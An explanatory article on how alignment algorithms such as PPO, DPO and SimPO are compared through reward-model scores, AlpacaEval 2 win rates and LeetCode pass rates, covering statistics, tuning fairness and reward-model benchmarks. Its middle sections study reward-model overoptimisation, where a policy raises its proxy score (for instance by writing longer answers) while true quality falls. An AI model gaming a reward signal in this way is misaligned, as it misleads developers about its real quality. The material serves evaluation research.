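# Reward Model Scores, AlpacaEval 2 and LeetCode as Measures for Comparing Alignment Algorithms

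## Alignment algorithms and the three ways of scoring them

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). An alignment algorithm is a training procedure for the next stage. It adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer, or that pass an automatic check such as a program's tests.

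Many such algorithms exist, and anyone who proposes another has to show that it does better than the older ones. The evidence is usually a table of scores, which commonly includes the mean score that a reward model gives to the trained model's answers, the win rate on a chat benchmark called AlpacaEval 2, and the share of tests that the model's programs pass on exercises from LeetCode, a programming website. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses all three to compare a new algorithm, QRPO, with three older ones.

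### The shared objective

Most alignment algorithms aim at the same target, whatever their names suggest:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is an answer to it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reward $R(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good the answer is. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's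 answers. It is zero when the two models agree and is measured in nats.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes distance from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving one nat further away is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

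The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. Suppose one answer earns 0.2 more than another. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting favours it by a factor of $e^2$, about 7; with $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion. So the same algorithm on the same data can produce a model close to the reference or one very different from it, depending on $\beta$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute directly for a language model, so much of the design of newer algorithms is aimed at avoiding that computation.

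### From preferences to a reward

For a programming problem the reward can come from running the program. For a request such as "help me word this letter" there is nothing to run, so developers fit a reward model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another language model mark the better one, and train a network to output a single number for each answer. The link between the numbers and the marks is usually the Bradley–Terry formula:

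$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives the first a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the second score and lowers the first.

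Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also have given 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero, and a mean score is meaningful only when compared with another score from the same reward model. The formula also makes an assumption about people's preferences. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real annotators' preferences need not follow this pattern.

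### Two families of algorithms

The older family samples and scores answers during training. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward itself. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward, and an answer counts as good only if its reward exceeds that estimate. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value model and compares each answer with others the policy gave to the same prompt. Both methods have the advantage that the feedback always concerns what the model currently writes, but the training loop is complicated and slow, since generating text takes much longer than reading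 stored text.

The newer family fits a loss to stored answers. Its model case is DPO (direct preference optimisation), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues. They took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. With the trained policy in place of the optimal one, the loss is

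$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer of a stored pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the start the policy equals the reference model, the bracket is zero, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the larger updates. No separate reward model and no sampling are necessary, and that is why DPO is cheap. One oddity deserves mention: the loss rewards only the gap between the two answers, so, as Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes, training can lower the probability of both, the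 rejected one faster.

The other methods in this family differ from DPO in what the loss fits. REBEL uses the size of the reward difference between two answers, while DPO uses only which answer is preferred. SimPO replaces DPO's ratio with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. QRPO fits the reward of a single answer, so it doesn't need pairs. All of these methods can use stored answers that are off-policy (sampled from the model before training) or offline (taken from an existing dataset, often written by other models), and this choice can matter as much as the loss.

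A comparison of alignment algorithms has to be based on what the trained model writes, because the loss can't serve as the measure of success, at least for DPO. Zhang and Ranganath show that a change to the model can improve the ordering of a stored pair while shifting probability, overall, towards answers that people like less.

### Three measures

The cheapest way to score an alignment algorithm is to let the trained model answer prompts that it didn't see in training, score the answers with a reward model, and average the scores. This takes one pass of the reward model per answer, on hardware that the experimenters already have. Matrenok and colleagues used DPO to train an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its mean score from a reward model called ArmoRM rose from 0.152 to 0.194. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether that is a large gain. ArmoRM had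 also ranked the answers used for training, so the score measures how well the algorithm optimised its target. Past some point, a policy can raise such a score while its answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

AlpacaEval 2 replaces the reward model with a judge, a language model that compares two answers. The experimenter supplies the trained model's answers to 805 fixed instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, compares each one with GPT-4 Turbo's existing answer to the same instruction and estimates the probability that the tested answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, so the scale has a fixed point, which reward scores lack. The paper also introduces the length-controlled win rate, which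 estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs less than ten dollars and takes less than three minutes, while a thousand comparisons by human annotators cost 300 dollars and take about ten hours. The documentation advises against using the benchmark for important decisions such as whether to release a model. In the DPO experiment just described, the win rate rose from 10.8% to 53.7%.

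Mean reward and win rate can rank models differently even when both are based on the same preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mean reward is the average log-odds of beating the baseline, plus a constant. For example, if model A's reward is 4 above the baseline's on one prompt and 1 below it on another, while model B's is 1 above it on both, A has the higher mean reward. But A's win probabilities are 98% and 27%, which average 63%, while B's is 73% on both prompts.

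The LeetCode measure checks whether a model's programs work, so it doesn't need a judge to rate the responses. The model receives a problem statement and writes a program, which a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) runs on the problem's test cases. The test-case pass rate is the share of tests passed, averaged over problems. *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplies Python problems with more than a hundred tests each, split at July 2024 so that a model trained before then can't have seen the later problems. Running the tests takes only computing time, though someone has to build and secure the sandbox. Starting from the same Llama model, DPO raised the pass rate from 20.9% to 30.2%. A stricter measure, pass@1, counts a program only if it passes every test, so a program that fails one test in a hundred has a test-case pass rate of 0.99 but scores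 0 on pass@1.

### What a fair comparison needs

Alignment algorithms have settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, and experimenters try several values and keep the best. This is harmless only if they choose the settings on different prompts from the ones they report scores on. Suppose fifty runs are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the fifty will then score, on average, more than two points above the mean by luck alone. To avoid this, experimenters report scores on a held-out set of prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the settings. Matrenok and colleagues split their test data in half, chose the settings on one half and reported scores on the other.

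The same arithmetic explains why the tuning budget must be equal. Trying fifty settings for a new algorithm and only one for an older algorithm gives the new one a two-point advantage, before counting any real benefit of tuning. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each algorithm. But the two families use computing power differently. With the same number of runs and the same preference data, PPO still needs far more computing power than DPO, and whether budgets should be equal in runs or in computing hours is unsettled.

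Then there is chance in the measurement itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the average on this sample and the average on the whole population. For $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$ it is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$, and when each score is either 0 or 1, with mean $p$, it becomes

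$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For AlpacaEval 2 with a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/805}=0.0176$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±3.5 points. The judge gives probabilities, so the binary formula is an upper bound, but it is close to the reported values. Matrenok and colleagues report standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points for win rates around 50%. For the starting model, at 10.8%, they report 1.1 points, which also matches the formula. LeetCode test sets are smaller, so their scores are noisier. With 114 problems and a pass rate of 30%, the formula gives a standard error of up to 4.3 points.

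An error bar on one model does not yet settle whether it beats another. If two models had faced separate samples of questions, their errors would combine to $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.8^2}$, or 2.5 points, and a difference would need to exceed 4.9 points to clear the usual 95% threshold. But both face the same 805 instructions, and tend to do well on the same ones. A paired comparison uses this. It takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences:

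$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 1.8 points, and the significance threshold drops to 3.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as that of a single model. On one of the datasets of Matrenok and colleagues, DPO reached a win rate of 53.7% and SimPO 49.6%. That 4.1-point gap would be significant in a paired test with a correlation of 0.5, but not in an unpaired test. Readers can't compute the correlation from the published averages alone, so they have to guess it.

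Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from random variation in its answers. In Wang's example, HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, however. Two runs with different random seeds yield two different policies, and an error bar over prompts describes only the one tested. In practice, evaluations often fail to account for these sources of noise. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, was motivated by the problem that a model evaluated twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors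 of typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Ranking models and ranking algorithms

Even if a sound evaluation shows that model A clearly beats model B on unseen prompts, that is little evidence about the algorithms that trained them unless everything else was the same. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same starting model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, with both algorithms on five preference datasets and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 58.7 against 58.4 for DPO on a dataset called Nectar, and 62.2 against 61.0 on UltraFeedback. A laboratory that used DPO on UltraFeedback would therefore have a better model than one that used PPO on Nectar, by 61.0 to 58.7, even though PPO did better on both datasets.

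The data affected the results much more than the algorithm did in these experiments. When Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Lambert, who co-wrote that study, writes in his textbook chapter that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the initial model and the data. To attribute a difference in scores to the algorithm, an experimenter therefore has to run each algorithm from the same reference model, with the same prompts, source of reward and tuning budget, and with several seeds.

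The choice of starting model can also make a score misleading. Matrenok and colleagues object to taking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned with many benchmarks in mind, and training it further on a narrow chat dataset until its AlpacaEval 2 score rises. The higher score is real, but the model may have become worse at tasks that aren't in the results table.

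## Reward model scores and overoptimisation, from 2020

The reward model's score was the natural first measure for comparing alignment algorithms. Training is meant to raise this score, so if it stays flat, training has failed at its direct objective. The score also takes so little compute that experimenters can measure it at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved part-way through training) and track its rise. But a reward model only approximates the judgements that its developers collected, and a rising score doesn't show where that approximation is wrong.

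In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and optimised policies against it to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference for the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. The team also tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. This stopped helping sooner, and at a lower quality, than using the reward model.

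### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human labellers would be very expensive because each point on the curve needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined what counted as a good answer. They used it to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with both models. In most experiments the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. They shifted all scores to give this starting policy an average of zero, so a positive gold score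 is an improvement on the start.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimisation. The distance from the starting policy has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

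To derive this formula, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, picking the best of $n$ multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is $\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$. The average of $\ln u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

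Gold reward first rose and later fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and fit these two curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ is the real improvement from each step away from the starting model, and $b$ is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

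The best-of-n curve has slope $a-2bd$, which is zero at $d=a/2b$. The peak therefore lies at a KL divergence of $a^2/4b^2$, and the gold reward there is $a^2/4b$. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a-b-b\ln d$. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward equals $b$ times that distance. Beyond the peak the two curves fall at different speeds. Best-of-n is back at zero, no better than the starting policy, when $d$ has doubled and the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning gets back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. (Its formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't describe the very first steps.)

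The table works through best-of-n with invented constants, $a=1$ and $b=0.25$.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 answers per prompt. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats, because the distance grows with the logarithm of $n$. The score falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would require sampling about 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

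Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later extended the experiment to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, but it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, with no visible change at the point where the gold reward began to fall.

Their appendix includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt can vary this erratically, and the smooth hump appears only in averages over many prompts.

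### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more resistant to overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a modest fall in it shifts the peak considerably. With $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

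More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a clear gain, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

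Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The experiments covered only these two policy sizes.

Most surprisingly, the KL penalty, which is part of the shared objective of most alignment algorithms, did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy in these experiments. It made runs settle closer to the start, but stopping an unpenalised run early would have done as well. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the settings of PPO, which already limits how far each update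 can move the policy. The result therefore may not apply to KL penalties in general.

For the gold reward to fall rather than level off, the proxy must be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that the proxy places 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They expect systematic errors of this kind to account for most of $b$.

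This also suggests that collecting new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model would help. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model at each, the fitted formula implies an extra gold reward of $b\,d\ln k$. This result relies on simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it. When algorithms are compared, one that gets fresh labels during training has an advantage over one that learns from a fixed dataset, and that advantage comes from the labels.

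The gold model is the weak point of the design because it resembles the proxies in architecture, labels without noise, and isn't a person. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and optimisation can also exploit these mistakes. A synthetic experiment doesn't capture them, so the true fall could be worse than the measured one.

### Methods without a separate reward model

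DPO and its relatives never query a reward model on new text, which might spare them from overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Reddit summarisation data in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC, that apply different losses to the scaled gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. DPO's loss always falls a little as the gap widens. IPO's loss penalises any deviation from a gap of exactly 1, while SLiC's stops falling once the gap reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ for each loss and size, which gave 63 final policies. The gold measure was a GPT-4 Turbo judge, which compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones in the dataset.

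As $\beta$ fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates again rose and then dropped for all three losses. Many of the loosely constrained runs had their best checkpoint after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so any single policy's place on the curve is uncertain. The curve's shape is much more certain because it recurs across losses and model sizes, and it also appeared with a Gemma model on a different dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit them about equally well.

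IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same $\beta$ and suffered less from overoptimisation, so ranking two algorithms at the same $\beta$ is not necessarily a fair comparison. Policy size also matters for ranking, because it had a large effect in these runs, unlike in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much more resistant. This is probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy reward model.

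That built-in reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, they found a weak relation only when they compared models of different sizes. The training loss predicted the win rate no better, so neither number is much help in choosing a checkpoint.

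Their explanation is that the preference data don't constrain the policy enough. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers that the reference model considers equally likely, and the dataset might contain one comparison that prefers the first to the second and another that prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever those two answers are equally probable. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on the third answer, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a lot of probability can shift to answers outside the data. In small simulated problems, training with each of the three losses did shift probability to such answers.

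One way the models drifted was by producing longer outputs, and the weaker models were the most prone to this. But adding a length penalty to the training objective did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from overoptimising.

### How many comparisons the distance can rest on

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They imagine a large stock of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of the stock is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy to move $K$ nats from the reference. The average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then has a ceiling:

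$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both halves of the ceiling follow from the fact that the best of $N$ independent normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than choose the top one of those $2pM$. Best-of-n sampling moves a policy a distance of roughly $\ln n$ nats, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a choice among about $e^K$ answers. The smaller of $2pM$ and $e^K$ sets the ceiling. The proof holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a policy. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the square root of the logarithm is the correct order of growth in this model.

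In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats when the data doubles and about 2.3 when it grows tenfold. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With $p=1$, the ceiling rises only from $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons to $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$, for many values of $n$, to 8,192 stored answers for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form, $\sqrt{\ln M}$, explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it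 did slightly better than the predicted form when the labels contained realistic noise. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the predicted form. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow, logarithmic growth but gives weaker support for the exact square root.

There are three other reasons to be careful about the numbers. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and part of the gain from more data comes from more varied prompts. The optimisation only selected or reweighted stored answers, without training a policy. The theory also assumes that a comparison is informative only about the two answers in it, whereas most of a real reward model's value comes from generalising to answers outside its training data.

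Still, in this model the limit depends on the data and the distance from the reference model, and the choice of loss affects only how close a method gets to that limit. Two methods that learn from the same fixed comparisons therefore have the same limit at any given distance. If one scores far higher, it may have used the data better, or it may just have moved further from the reference model.

### Comparing algorithms by reward and distance

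A single mean reward can't separate these cases, so the experimenter trains each algorithm with several values of $\beta$, saves checkpoints, and plots each checkpoint's reward against its KL divergence from the common starting model. Measuring the divergence takes little extra work and is possible even for SimPO, whose loss contains no reference model.

Suppose algorithm A reaches a gold reward of 0.8 at 5 nats, 1.0 at 10 and 0.7 at 30, while B reaches 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 at the same distances. A is better for a developer who wants to stay near the reference model, perhaps to protect skills that the reward doesn't cover, but B has the higher peak. A paper that trained both at one setting could have reported either as the winner, depending on the setting. If one curve lies above the other at every distance, the ranking doesn't depend on the setting.

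Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward, such as switching from British to American spelling, and these changes add to the divergence. So 10 nats may be past the peak in gold reward for one algorithm and well before it for another. The comparison therefore has to include both peaks, and a second plot, of gold reward against proxy reward, is a useful supplement. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on that plot, though reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.

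The vertical axis also needs to show reward from a held-out model, one that played no part in training. In the KL penalty experiment, the penalised runs had more proxy reward than the unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. Plotting the training reward against KL divergence would therefore have made the penalty look like an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has a boxed warning never to evaluate such a system only with the reward model that trained it, and recommends also using human preferences, external reward models or factual checks.

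Researchers often fall short of this standard. Matrenok and colleagues, for example, used ArmoRM to label the training answers, choose the settings and report the reward. This is risky because the reward can rise while the AlpacaEval score falls, as happened in one training run published in 2026.

A held-out reward model is a useful check only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the training reward model's. If both started from the same base model or learned from the same preference data, they probably share some mistakes, and a policy that exploits those will score too high on both. Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings. Experimenters also make the held-out score less independent when they use it to pick checkpoints or values of $\beta$. They are then optimising for that score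 too, though more weakly, and need a third measure for the final report.

### Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

Developers test a reward model before they use it, usually by giving it answers whose order is already known and counting how often it scores the right one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a hard version of this test, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Most of the prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the areas, the model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the model should score every correct answer above every wrong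 one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones. The best of more than a hundred reward models averaged 84.1%, and models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Accuracy of this kind predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two, and *RM-Bench* (2024), a similar test, finds that reward models with higher scores yield larger gains when they select among a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to coding and mathematics problems. Accuracy predicts the results of training less well. Malik and colleagues call their benchmark a helpful signal for PPO, a more modest claim than they make for best-of-n. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward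 models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes. Its accuracy on random pairs is still about 98%. Picking the highest-scoring of two answers gives a bad one 2% of the time, but picking from a hundred gives a bad one 63% of the time, and picking from five hundred 99%. Random pairs test the reward model on answers the policy writes before training, while training shifts the policy towards the answers that score highest.

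*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the other side. It used different reward models in DPO training and had people vote on the resulting language models. Of the measures tested, accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the reward model scores only stored answers, which are close to those in the tests, whereas PPO can keep moving the policy toward answers the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues also observed that a reward model's lower-bound score may predict the outcome better than its average, since a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. That fits the invented case, in which a single flaw ruins an otherwise excellent model.

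Later work has tried to improve the test by measuring more than the share of correct rankings. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies they trained. A stricter score, which also requires the rationale to be sound, correlated at 0.95. In one comparison, two reward models were about equally accurate, but the policy trained with one improved, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose. The gap between the two correlations probably overstates the case against accuracy, because all the models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The stricter score is also the paper's own proposal and needs independent testing.

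*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes as equally harmful, although some do no damage to training, such as misordering two answers that the policy will practically never write. It argues that certain errors even help. Its modified accuracy, which weights each mistake by the harm it does to training, usually correlated better than standard accuracy with the final policy's performance across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak. For the narrower task of matching individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-n and PPO results.

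No reward model is best for every policy. Malik and colleagues found that for reinforcement learning, the reward model should come from the same family of base models as the policy, and that performance can drop significantly if it doesn't. The reward model at the top of a leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for a particular experiment. If a comparison of alignment algorithms uses a single reward model and PPO does badly, the cause may be a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, and another reward model with a lower test score could reverse the result.

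## AlpacaEval and the correction for length, 2023 to 2024

Training can raise a reward model's score without improving the answers, so researchers also wanted a score that was not used in training. By 2023 the strongest general-purpose language models were about as good as a crowd-worker at predicting which of two answers most people would prefer, and they cost far less. AlpacaEval 2 grew out of a project that used such models to rank alignment algorithms.

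### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator for experiments on learning from preferences. Researchers can use it to train models with several methods on preference labels from language models, rank the methods with language-model judges, and then pay people to label data only for the best one. This is useful only if the methods rank in the same order as they would with human feedback.

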